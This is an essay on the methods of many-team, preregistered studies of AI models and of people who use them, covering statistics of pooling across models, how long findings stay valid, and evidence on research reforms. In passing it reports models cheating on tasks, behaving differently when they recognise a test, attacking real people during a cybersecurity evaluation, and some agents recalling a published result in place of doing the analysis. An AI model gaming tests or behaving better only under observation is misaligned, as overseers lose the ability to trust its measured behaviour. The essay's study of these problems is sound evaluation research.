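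In the study of whether chatbots flatter writers, ten human teams could each write a prompt based on their own idea of flattery, and agents could then produce twenty rewordings of each prompt. Comparing the rewordings would show, with little extra work, how much the exact phrasing matters. The organizers should analyze the 200 rewordings as ten groups, because rewordings of the same prompt are not independent designs.

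The time people have to review the work would still limit these studies. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work on problems in mathematics and physical science for several weeks, and estimate that they would need months to review everything the agents produced. Organizers should decide in advance how many agent analyses people will check, and choose which ones at random.

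### What to disclose, and how to measure shared errors

Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the exact prompts they give to agents, just as they publish code and data. Their own results strongly support this, since a single instruction could change the conclusion. A many-team study should also publish the model versions, the audit rules, and how many analyses were run, rejected and left out.

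The agents' logs should also be public. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of two automated research systems in which a reviewer's judgments of whether a study was flawed were correct 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time with the working files.

Disclosure makes errors easier to find but does not stop different agents from making the same ones. Models learn from many of the same textbooks, articles and programs, so they tend to pick up the same standard methods and misconceptions. They may also have learned the published result. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled the result of the soccer study instead of analyzing the data. If many agents did this, their matching answers would look like successful replications.

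Having one agent check another does not fully solve the problem. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that a team in a protein design competition found that a separate reviewing agent helped but could miss errors because it shared the other agents' assumptions. Torres also describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents that tries to choose reviewers from different model families. This is sensible, but the 25 models in Li and colleagues' study were still much more alike than the scholars were.

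Organizers can measure the overlap by planting known errors in a set of analyses and recording which ones each agent misses. Suppose that two agents each miss 20% of the errors. If their misses were independent, both would overlook the same error 4% of the time. If they both overlook it 15% of the time, the correlation between their misses is

$$\frac{0.15 - 0.20^2}{0.20 \times 0.80} \approx 0.69,$$

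and ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent checkers. Some errors are hard for everyone, so a few human teams should take the same test for comparison. If the human teams' misses overlap much less, the organizers should spend the next part of their budget on another human team instead of more agents.

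## Pooling the results and judging whether they hold for new models

When the teams have finished, the organizers have to combine their estimates and decide which models the result applies to. They can easily compute an average, but it is harder to estimate how far that average could be from the effect of a model nobody tested. How well they can estimate this depends mainly on how many different models the teams used.

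### Averaging over sites and models

Take the trial of whether four weeks with a chatbot lower trust between people, and suppose that each site randomly assigns people to one of several chatbots or to a puzzle app. The organizers get an estimate for each combination of site *i* and model *j*, which they can write as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + p_i + m_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect, $p_i$ and $m_j$ are the amounts by which that site and that model differ from it, and $e_{ij}$ is sampling error. With *L* sites, *M* models and *N* participants in two equal groups, the variance of the overall average is roughly

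$$\frac{\tau_P^2}{L} + \frac{\tau_M^2}{M} + \frac{4}{N},$$

where $\tau_P$ and $\tau_M$ are the standard deviations of the true effect between sites and between models. The last term is the sampling variance of a difference between two groups of *N*/2 people, in standard deviations of individual scores. The formula ignores interactions, such as a chatbot that lowers trust only in Japan.

For example, suppose the site deviation is 0.05, close to the median of 0.06 that Holzmeister and colleagues found between populations. The model deviation of 0.20 is an assumption, close to the 0.23 they found between experimental designs. With 4,000 participants, two possible designs compare as follows.

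| Design | Variance from sites | Variance from models | Sampling variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sites, 2 models | 0.0001 | 0.0200 | 0.0010 | 0.15 |
| 5 sites, 8 models | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.0010 | 0.08 |

Both designs have 40 combinations of site and model, with 100 people in each, but the second almost halves the standard error. Recruiting another 4,000 people for the first design would only lower its standard error from 0.145 to 0.144, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only two models.

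The comparison reverses if the organizers only want to describe the models they tested. They can then drop the model term, which leaves a standard error of 0.034 for the first design and 0.039 for the second. A planned list of models counts as a sample only if the organizers name the population it represents, such as general-purpose chatbots that major developers released in the past year. They also have to decide in advance whether to weight every model equally. If most people use one of the eight chatbots, an average weighted by users will mainly reflect that chatbot, and an unweighted average will be a poor guide to what happens to a typical user.

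### What to expect from the next model

Suppose that the trial with five sites and eight models finds that trust falls by 0.30 on average. The 95% confidence interval is 0.14 to 0.46, but it covers only the average over models. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect of one new model should fall, also has to include the variation between models:

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.08^2} = 0.30 \pm 0.42.$$

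The prediction interval for a new chatbot runs from −0.12 to 0.72. The organizers can be confident that chatbots lower trust on average and still expect about one new chatbot in twelve to leave it unchanged or raise it. Adding teams would narrow the interval only slightly. Even with unlimited sites, models and participants, it would extend 0.39 either side of the average effect, compared with 0.42 now.

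In practice the interval is wider, because the organizers have to estimate the model deviation from the same eight models. A *t*-distribution with seven degrees of freedom allows for this and widens the interval to 0.51 either side. If the estimate from eight models were 0.20, the true deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.41. With two models, the range would be 0.09 to more than 6, which is too wide to be useful.

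*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report $\tau^2$ along with the average, so that others can pool the results.

### Related models and future models

The formula treats the models as independent draws, but versions from one developer usually share training data and methods, so they tend to deviate in the same direction. Suppose the model variance is split evenly, with 0.02 between families of models and 0.02 between versions within a family. Eight models from eight families would give a standard error of 0.08, as before. If all eight were versions from one family, the standard error would be 0.15, slightly more than two unrelated models would give, because adding versions doesn't average out the deviation they share.

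The organizers could easily miss this. The eight versions would differ from one another by only about 0.14, so the estimated variation would be too small and the prediction interval too narrow for a model from another family. Models from different developers can also be related, as in Li and colleagues' study, where 25 models made very similar predictions.

A future model isn't a random draw either, because developers change their models on purpose, sometimes in response to research. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an example. Models did a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark. The line reduced the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%, but it reduced Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. Four days earlier, peralice had posted that models often keep cheating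 even when they are obviously being tested.

These results are tentative, since they come from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, but they illustrate that a prediction interval covers only new models that resemble the old ones. Anyone who had pooled results from models like Fable 5.1 would have predicted a drop of a few percentage points for the next version, and the actual drop was 27 points.

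### Errors that every team shares

An error that every team makes stays in the average, as it does with a panel of AI analysts, and adding teams only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Trials with people can have this problem because participants at every site know they are in a study.

Models can often recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognize a test, and evaluation invariance as the extent to which the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The post cites Anthropic's automated audits, where Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in 43% of the transcripts and this influenced a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The post's main criticism is that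 Anthropic says little about how much this recognition changes the model's behavior, or in what direction.

Suppose a model cheats on 30% of tasks in ordinary use but on only 10% when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 40% of tests, the teams will measure a cheating rate of 22%. If its successor cheats at the same two rates but recognizes 80% of tests, they will measure 14%. Thirty teams could agree that cheating had fallen, even though the successor would still cheat on 30% of tasks in ordinary use.

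The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and Anthropic have a similar disagreement about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Models can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5, during an AISI cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers simulated the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models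 from other providers gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behavior as evidence of a real failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Organizers should therefore not discard every run in which a model says it suspects a test.

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Teams can measure part of this effect by telling the model, in a random half of the runs, that it is being tested, as peralice's experiment did. A large difference between the halves suggests that the other results may not carry over to ordinary use. A small difference doesn't rule this out, because a model that already suspects a test may behave the same whether or not it is told. Teams should also vary how realistic the tasks are and, if developers will share them, compare the results with records of real use.

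Reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion may become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Why findings expire

A result can be correct for every model in a study but out of date by the time somebody uses it. Munger's *Temporal Validity* treats this as a problem of external validity, which is whether a finding holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. Temporal validity is whether the finding holds in a future setting, and Munger points out that the setting where people apply a finding is always in the future.

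In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) summarize Munger's argument as the claim that researchers generally cannot predict results in new settings without making strong assumptions. They reply that researchers can, and sometimes must, use what they already know about a subject, and they think Munger is too pessimistic about research in practice.

Knowing why an effect occurs would help researchers predict whether it will hold for a new chatbot. If trust falls because people suspect that a chatbot wrote their partner's messages, a better chatbot probably won't restore it. But if trust falls because the chatbot gives overcautious advice, an update could restore it. The pooled average is the same in both cases, so the teams need to test why the effect occurs as well as measure its size.

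Munger has since distinguished contained experiments from uncontained ones, in a passage quoted in Rubin's *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions*. Researchers who repeat a contained experiment can plausibly expect the same result, but they expect the result of an uncontained one to vary with time and context. One way to tell the two apart is to compare the speed of experimentation with the "drift in the phenomenon". By this standard, sending prompts to an archived model is a contained experiment, and sending them to a hosted model can come close if the teams finish within days. An 18-month project with people and commercial chatbots is uncontained.

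This argument is awkward for anyone who wants more many-team studies. *Knowledge Decays* argues that researchers spend too much effort on the internal validity of single projects, meaning the certainty that the treatment caused the result. Munger complains in *The Incoherence of Science Reform* that reformers favor simple, strict rules that fit on a checklist. A preregistered trial with 30 sites could satisfy every rule on such a checklist and still have tested a chatbot that people no longer use.

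But *Knowledge Decays* also suggests that quantitative descriptions offer a partial solution, because researchers can keep them up to date at much lower cost than causal findings. For example, a count of how often people ask chatbots for personal advice is much cheaper to repeat than a trial of how that advice affects them.

### Two years from trial to journal

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas for real product problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Experts rated the solutions without knowing which group had produced them.

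Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it.

The working paper came out in 2025, and *Organization Science* published the article online in June 2026, about two years after the trial. That two-year gap is about fifty times the average wait for the next eligible model in Thomas and colleagues' study. Participants in the July workshop used GPT-4o, which OpenAI plans to shut down seven months after the article appeared.

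The delay matters less if the result also holds for newer models, but a trial with essentially one model cannot show whether it does. If the model deviation is again 0.20, the prediction interval for individuals using another model is

$$0.37 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.11^2} = 0.37 \pm 0.59,$$

or about −0.2 to 1.0. The deviation appears twice because both the tested model and the new one may be unusual. (The 0.11 is the trial's own standard error.) The trial's ordinary confidence interval, which leaves out both deviations, is only 0.17 to 0.58.

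This calculation doesn't account for the direction in which models have changed. Later models are much more capable, and most participants had little experience in prompting, so the benefit today is more likely to be larger than smaller. *The Cybernetic Teammate* similarly says that its effect sizes indicate a direction and won't hold precisely for future models, but that the underlying mechanisms, such as a continuous supply of creative suggestions, should persist.

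That is reasonable for the quality of ideas, which was higher with AI from the first stage of the task. It is less certain for another finding. Each group proposed five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI. The researchers suggest that the AI may have made people overconfident by praising their ideas. If so, the problem could disappear with a model trained to flatter less, or get worse with one that flatters more.

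### How long different claims should last

If researchers measured a model version's behavior correctly, their finding stays true of that version. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. But fewer people need that information as users move to other models.

Claims about how people react to AI should usually last longer, because people change more slowly than models. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 3,552 people, most of whom played economic games for money. In a trust game, players sent money 73% of the time when a human had made their partner's decisions, but only 62% when ChatGPT had. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other, fell from 57% to 49%. When people did not know whether they faced a human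 or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did with humans.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that this study also took about two years to reach a journal. Its main result has probably aged better than a measurement of ChatGPT's abilities would have. Petrova explains that ChatGPT mostly made generous choices and that people lost money because they expected it to be selfish. Replacing ChatGPT with a more generous model would not change what people expect, at least not immediately.

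But expectations can change with experience. In Dvorak and colleagues' data, people who had used ChatGPT before reacted about as negatively as those who hadn't, but the two groups may differ in other ways. The games were also one-time encounters between strangers, mostly in the United Kingdom. Other evidence on whether people's behavior is stable is mixed. Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase in AI use by survey participants over three years, whereas METR had trouble repeating its trial within a year because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some effects on people, including most of the benefits that uplift trials measure, also depend heavily on what the model can do, and there is little reason to expect these effects to hold for newer models.

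A claim about a trend, such as "each generation of models flatters users less", can still hold after any one model is replaced, but researchers need several comparable measurements to make it.

### A comparison repeated every season

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs such a series, comparing a team of its ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions about future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

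| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap roughly doubled before it nearly closed. A straight line through the first four scores would have predicted a gap of about 30 points in spring 2026. A single large study in mid-2025 would have correctly found that professionals were far ahead, but readers would have been wrong to rely on it a year later. In mid-2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true at the time and that the models are now close.

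The latest gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), and so could the change since spring. The result also depends on which bots are included. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the claim that bots have caught up with professionals holds for the best ten but not for the average entrant. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

The series does not show why the gap closed, because it has no score between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and the questions, the bots and the models behind them all changed from season to season. Another Metaculus measurement can help. According to *FutureEval*, the platform also runs major models on a fixed prompt, so differences between models do not depend on how well someone built a bot. This test is cheap enough to run on most open questions, while the main bot tournament takes place every four months and the professionals forecast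 only a subset of its questions.

A second repeated comparison came to a similar conclusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that another round of the same benchmark would "merely reset the clock on the fundamental flaw rather than fix it". Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its general point is correct. A flawed test repeats its flaw every season, and the resulting trend can look convincing. Two series with different questions and scoring give some protection, though both could still favor the kinds of question that models answer well.

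### Keeping a result up to date

Organizers can run a large study to establish whether an effect exists and how much it varies, and repeat a small one to see when those findings may have changed. The plan should include a dated statement of what the findings cover, conditions that trigger a rerun, and a core test that the teams repeat.

The scope statement says what the result covers and when it lapses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to state where readers should not extrapolate a finding, and lists generalization to later model versions as a separate threat. For the trust trial, with the wider intervals that allow for having only eight models, the statement might read:

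"In March 2027, eight named chatbots lowered the amount that people at five sites sent in the trust game by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, compared with a puzzle app (95% interval 0.11 to 0.49). For a similar new chatbot, the expected reduction is between −0.21 and 0.81 standard deviations. These estimates do not cover chatbots that act on a user's behalf. This statement expires on 31 March 2028 unless the teams renew it."

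The teams then need rules for deciding when to repeat the study early. The thresholds below are examples.

| What changes | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New models give unusual results in the core test | Three of the latest ten fall outside the prediction interval | Repeat the full study on current models |
| Developers withdraw the tested models | Half of them are gone | Repeat the full study on current models |
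| Chatbots gain an important new function | They remember users for months, or act for them | Test the new function as a separate treatment |
| People become more used to AI | Weekly use in the control group's population rises by 15 percentage points | Repeat the trial with people |
| Models react differently to tests | The effect of announcing the test changes by 10 percentage points | Redesign the tasks before any rerun |

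The first rule requires three models because single outliers are common. If nothing has changed, each new model has a 5% chance of falling outside a 95% prediction interval, and the chance that at least one of twenty independent models does so is 64%. The chance that three or more of ten fall outside is about 1%. A single outlier still deserves a note in the public record, since people may be using that model.

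Researchers can rerun the core test of a claim about model behavior on every new model. The short-story team could keep five of its 30 sets of prompts, each with 40 stories, two conditions and ten repetitions. At one cent per reply, the 4,000 replies would cost $40 per model, or $800 a year for twenty models. Half of the stories should stay the same so that results are comparable, and the rest should be new because a published story can end up in a later model's training data. Each round should also include an archived open-weight model. If its score on the fixed stories changes, some part of the test has changed, such as the software or the model that scores the answers.

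Repeating a trial with people is more expensive. Detecting whether an effect of 0.30 has disappeared takes about 350 participants, who would cost $14,000 at $40 each, before staff time. Detecting a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 would take more than 3,000, so an annual core test can catch only large changes. Each round should include several current chatbots and the same archived one. If the archived chatbot lowers trust less in 2028 than in 2027, people have probably changed, since the chatbot is the same.

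The organizers should register the whole series in advance and publish every round, including those that show no change. They also need a plan for when too few people will agree to join a control group without AI, as happened to METR. The archived chatbot can then serve as the comparison. The teams should start comparing its users with users of newer models while they still have a group without AI, so that the two parts of the series overlap.

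## Evidence and arguments for and against requiring such studies

A journal, funder or regulator could easily require a core test that costs $40 per model, but it would need good evidence that 30-site trials make findings more reliable before requiring one. The closest evidence comes from psychology and neighboring fields, where researchers began to adopt preregistration, Registered Reports and data sharing in the 2010s. The case for data sharing is fairly good, but the case for the other two is weaker than their advocates sometimes suggest.

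### What fewer positive results mean

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% rate of positive results is too high to be believable. Many psychology studies have low statistical power, so they often miss effects that exist. At 50% power, researchers who tested only true hypotheses would still get negative results half the time. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* concludes that researchers probably underreport negative results, either by leaving them unpublished or by p-hacking until they turn positive.

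The lower rate does not prove that the findings in Registered Reports are more often true. Suppose that in one field half of the hypotheses are true, studies have 80% power, and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive. The share of positive results is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 42.5\%,$$

and 94% of them are correct. In another field, only a tenth of the hypotheses are true and p-hacking has raised the false-positive rate to 40%. The share of positive results is then

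$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 44\%,$$

but only 18% of them are correct. The two fields would look the same in a count of positive results. Authors may also choose Registered Reports for claims they already doubt, which would lower the rate without any change in rigor.

Replication rates are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* describes a model in which half of all hypotheses are true, studies have 50% power and nobody p-hacks. In this model, 91% of significant findings are true, but only 58% would be expected to replicate, because replications can also miss real effects.

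Preregistration seems to change less when a journal has not committed in advance to publish the study. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar non-preregistered ones, leaving out Registered Reports. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group, but found 69% there and 68% in the other group. Effect sizes did not differ significantly either. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 people against 116) and more often justified their sample size with a power calculation.

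The preregistered and non-preregistered studies may have differed in other ways, since researchers choose whether to preregister. The comparison also covers only published studies, so it can't show how many preregistered studies with negative results were never published. A rule for AI research that required a plan but no report of the outcome would not solve that problem.

### A retracted success story

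In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published what looked like direct evidence that rigorous methods work. According to the Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working*, four laboratories spent six years replicating one another's new discoveries with large samples, preregistration and open materials. Across 16 findings, the replication effects averaged 97% of the size found in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about half in earlier projects. *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) reports that the Protzko paper put the replication rate at 86%.

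Nature Human Behaviour warned readers in December 2023 that it was considering criticisms of the paper, and retracted it on 24 September 2024, according to UNSW Business School (2024). According to the retraction notice, which Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the main claim, although the paper said they had. They had also chosen some of these measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, misstated what the project was designed to test, and reported their data and analyses incompletely.

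Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, explain that the project originally set out to test a different hypothesis, a "decline effect" in which merely investigating a phenomenon could make its effect shrink in later studies. The data did not support it, and the project's paper put most of those results in its supplement.

The design could not have supported the claim about rigor anyway, because all four laboratories had committed to the same practices and there was no comparison group. A high replication rate could have come from those practices or from a choice of effects that were easy to find. Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, adds that "original discoveries" sometimes meant effects from pilot studies and sometimes effects from the later confirmatory tests.

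The retraction removes one piece of evidence that large samples and preregistration work, though it doesn't show that they fail. It also shows that using four teams and a public registry doesn't make a claim reliable if nobody compares the paper with the plan. Hullman reports that two peer reviewers complained about missing details on the pilots before the journal published the paper. A requirement for AI studies should therefore name someone to compare the paper with the plan and give that person the power to delay publication.

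### Journals that require data

The evidence on data sharing is more encouraging. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), part of SCORE, examined 600 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. Only 24% of the papers had available data. The team could test 143 papers, some by rebuilding the dataset from its original source. It reproduced the results of 54% of these exactly and 74% at least approximately, meaning within 15%, or within 0.05 for a p-value.

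Analysts reproduced 77% of the papers exactly when they had both data and code, but only about 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset, according to Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*. Miske and colleagues also found higher reproducibility in journals that require data sharing. Such journals may attract more careful authors, so the rule may not be the cause.

Hardwicke and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of a rule in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, which compared articles published in Cognition before and after the journal made data sharing mandatory. The share of all articles with reusable data rose from about 6% (23 of 417) to 49% (85 of 174). The researchers then tried to reproduce the main numbers in 35 of the articles with usable data. They fully succeeded for 22, half of them only with the original authors' help.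 In the other 13, they could not reproduce at least one number, though this did not seem to undermine the conclusions.

Requiring researchers to share their data adds little work in research on models, where the data are prompts and replies that a script has already saved. But it only guards against reporting errors. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, whether a finding reproduces from the same data is almost uncorrelated with whether it replicates in new data.

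### The case for a requirement

Research on AI informs decisions about product releases, safety limits and public policy, so errors in it can do harm. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that overestimating what a system can do leads to hasty deployment and excessive reliance on it, while underestimating it leads to complacency and too little investment in safety. Medicine already has special rules for evidence with such consequences, and Vaccaro cites the American rules on registering clinical trials as a precedent for AI funders.

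As Vaccaro argued in reply to Horton, researchers who study models can also try many versions of an experiment, at almost no cost, until one gives the result they want. Voluntary registration will do least to stop the researchers who most want a particular result, because they can choose not to register.

A company that tests its own product profits from a good score, and it can choose the prompts, the settings and which results to publish. Outsiders may not see the best evidence, as when Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Daniël Lakens (2024), a psychologist who advocates preregistration, says that people can either trust scientists who do not mention flexible analyses or decide that peers should be able to check. Requiring that peers can check is easier to defend when the scientist works for the company selling the product.

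Outside teams would choose the tests instead of the developer. For this to work, the rule would also have to require the developer to give them the same version of the AI that customers use and let them publish without its approval.

### Objections to a requirement

A developer may retire a chatbot before a 30-site trial of it reaches a journal. A rule that held back all findings until such a trial was complete would leave the public with no evidence in the meantime. A better rule would let a single team publish at once, but limit how strongly anyone could state or act on the conclusion until others had tested it. Preregistration itself does not seem to slow journal review. In the comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, review took about 258 days for preregistered studies and 269 for the others.

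The complaint about cost is fairer. In the earlier budgets, a trial with people cost $401,000 with 30 sites and $220,800 with one team. If authors had to pay the difference, rich universities and AI companies would decide which claims count as established. Whoever wants to rely on the claim should pay instead, such as a regulator setting a limit or a developer advertising a benefit. A small team could then publish a finding and leave the large test to others, or contribute a design to it.

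Requiring many-team preregistered studies suits exploratory work badly, because organizers can't write a shared protocol for a phenomenon that nobody has defined yet. Devezer and colleagues, quoted in *The torture of straw men*, also dispute the claim that exploratory projects imply poor statistical practice. The simplest solution is to exempt exploratory findings until somebody wants to base a decision on them.

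The related fear that planning studies in advance makes research dull has little support so far. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes how 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers. They found the Registered Reports more rigorous and no less novel or creative. The ratings are opinions about quality, so they don't show whether the findings were true.

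A deeper objection is that these reforms treat the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues argued that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the theory and the statistical model, and that preregistration does little to improve either theories or that link. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* adds that even if every finding in psychology replicated, the field might only be collecting unconnected results. Hullman lost interest in most behavioral experiments because of the gap between what researchers want to conclude and what they can test.

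This criticism applies to much research on AI. Thirty teams could agree that a model gives higher ratings to stories that users claim as their own and still not know whether the model is flattering them, encouraging beginners or avoiding conflict. Only some of these explanations imply that the model would also praise a dangerous business plan. A many-designs study could reveal that the concept is unclear, but it can't supply a theory that none of the teams has. Organizers should first check that their measure predicts the behavior people care about, and drop the large study if it doesn't.

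Munger objects that Lakens wants to impose rules on all of social science without accepting the need for evidence that they improve research. The retracted paper shows that good evidence is hard to get. A funder could produce some by listing claims that qualify for a many-team test, then randomly assigning half to that test and half to a cheaper check. The second half would be the comparison group that Protzko's project lacked. Later studies of the same claims would show which half held up better.

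### What journals, conferences and funders ask for

Existing rules mostly concern disclosure and sharing. According to Western University, the proportion of journals in Miske and colleagues' sample that required authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025. CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials of AI, adds 14 items to the usual checklist, including the algorithm's version and how the developer updates it. A companion standard, SPIRIT-AI, covers the trial's plan.

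Machine learning conferences have promoted reproducibility checklists and shared code, but preregistration has not become a norm there. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Vaccaro asked conferences and journals to start by having authors state whether they preregistered and, if not, justify not doing so. Vaccaro also asked funders to consider making registration a condition of grants for experiments on AI agents. Psychological Science went further by calling for Registered Reports on language models, but it did not require them.

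*Principles and Guidelines* finds that the field has no common standards yet for trials with people and offers 33 guidelines as a starting point. It predicts that change will take time. The Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, a set of open-science rules for journals, took a decade after 2015 to spread and mature. Government institutes have tested models together, but mainly to improve their methods. None of these rules or exercises requires a many-team test for publishing a claim or releasing a model.

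### Cheaper safeguards

Several cheaper checks would catch many of the same errors.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One preregistered team, then an independent rerun with new materials | Lucky results, coding errors, effects of one particular wording | Errors in a measure that both teams use |
| Adversarial collaboration | A design that favors one side | Assumptions that both sides share |
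| Outside audit | Missing runs, changed plans, results that don't match the data | A poor design that the team carried out and reported honestly |
| Many-team study | Differences between designs, sites or analyses | Errors that all the teams share |

A second team can test a claim about a model cheaply. In the budget for the flattery study, one team's share of the work took 30 hours and $24 in credits, for a total of $1,224 if labor is paid at $40 an hour. Two teams that write their own prompts are too few to measure how much results vary between designs, but if their results contradict each other, readers know that the claim depends on the design. A second test costs more when the claim is about people, because the second team has to recruit participants again.

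In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on which results would count against each side. This method would suit the disagreement between the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic about why newer models behave better in tests. They could agree on tasks, a way to make some of them look more like ordinary use, and how large a difference in behavior would support each explanation. The method needs opponents who are willing to work together, and a neutral party to run the analysis if they quarrel.

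An audit is most useful when a developer has tested its own model. The auditor needs the plan, the complete logs and the code, and should report anything the developer withheld. Audits can be slow. The investigation that led to the retraction of Protzko's paper took more than seven months, according to Hullman.

### Choosing claims with a decision market

Only a few claims can get a many-team test, so funders need a way to choose them. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried using researchers' bets to choose. They started with 41 social science experiments run on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and published in PNAS from 2015 to 2018.

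Each of 162 researchers received tokens worth $50 to trade on whether each result would replicate. *Predicting replicability* explains that in markets like this, a contract pays one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.70 can therefore be read as a 70% forecast. The organizers had announced that they would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the rest. Because of the random picks, any study might be tested, which gave traders a reason to bet honestly on all of them.

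Ten of the top 12 studies replicated (83%), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33%) and neither of the two picked at random. In total, 14 of 26 studies replicated, and the average effect was 45% of the original size. The traders could tell strong findings from weak ones to some extent, although they rated their knowledge of the topics at only 2.3 out of 7 on average. With so few studies, the evidence is modest (p = 0.036), and Holzmeister and colleagues call it suggestive.

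In a simple poll before trading, the researchers' average forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.48, almost as high as the 0.51 for market prices. Organizers of AI studies can probably send out a questionnaire instead of running a market.

They should also use a different selection rule. Holzmeister and colleagues chose the extremes because they wanted to test the forecasts, and they note that claims with forecasts near 50% may offer the most information. To see why, suppose that decision makers act on whichever answer is more likely and that both kinds of error are equally costly. If a claim has probability *p* of being true, their decision is wrong with probability

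$$\min(p,\, 1-p).$$

This is 50% when *p* is 0.5 but only 10% when *p* is 0.9 or 0.1, so testing claims at those extremes would correct few errors. The study provides less evidence on how well forecasts work when *p* is near 0.5, since it replicated only two of the 17 studies in that range. Forecasters of AI findings would also have fewer past replications to learn from. A funder should therefore add a few randomly chosen claims to check how accurate the poll is.

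### A graded rule

The value of a test also depends on how long the claim will matter. Let *V* be the yearly loss from acting on a wrong answer, *T* the number of years the claim will stay relevant, *d* the time the study takes, *q* the probability that it corrects a wrong decision, and *C* its cost. The net value is then roughly

$$q\,V\,(T-d) - C.$$

*C* and *d* come from the earlier budgets. A study of a model takes three months with one team and six with 30, and a trial with people takes 10 months with one team and 18 with 30. For illustration, assume that one team has a 6% chance of correcting a wrong decision and a many-team study has a 10% chance.

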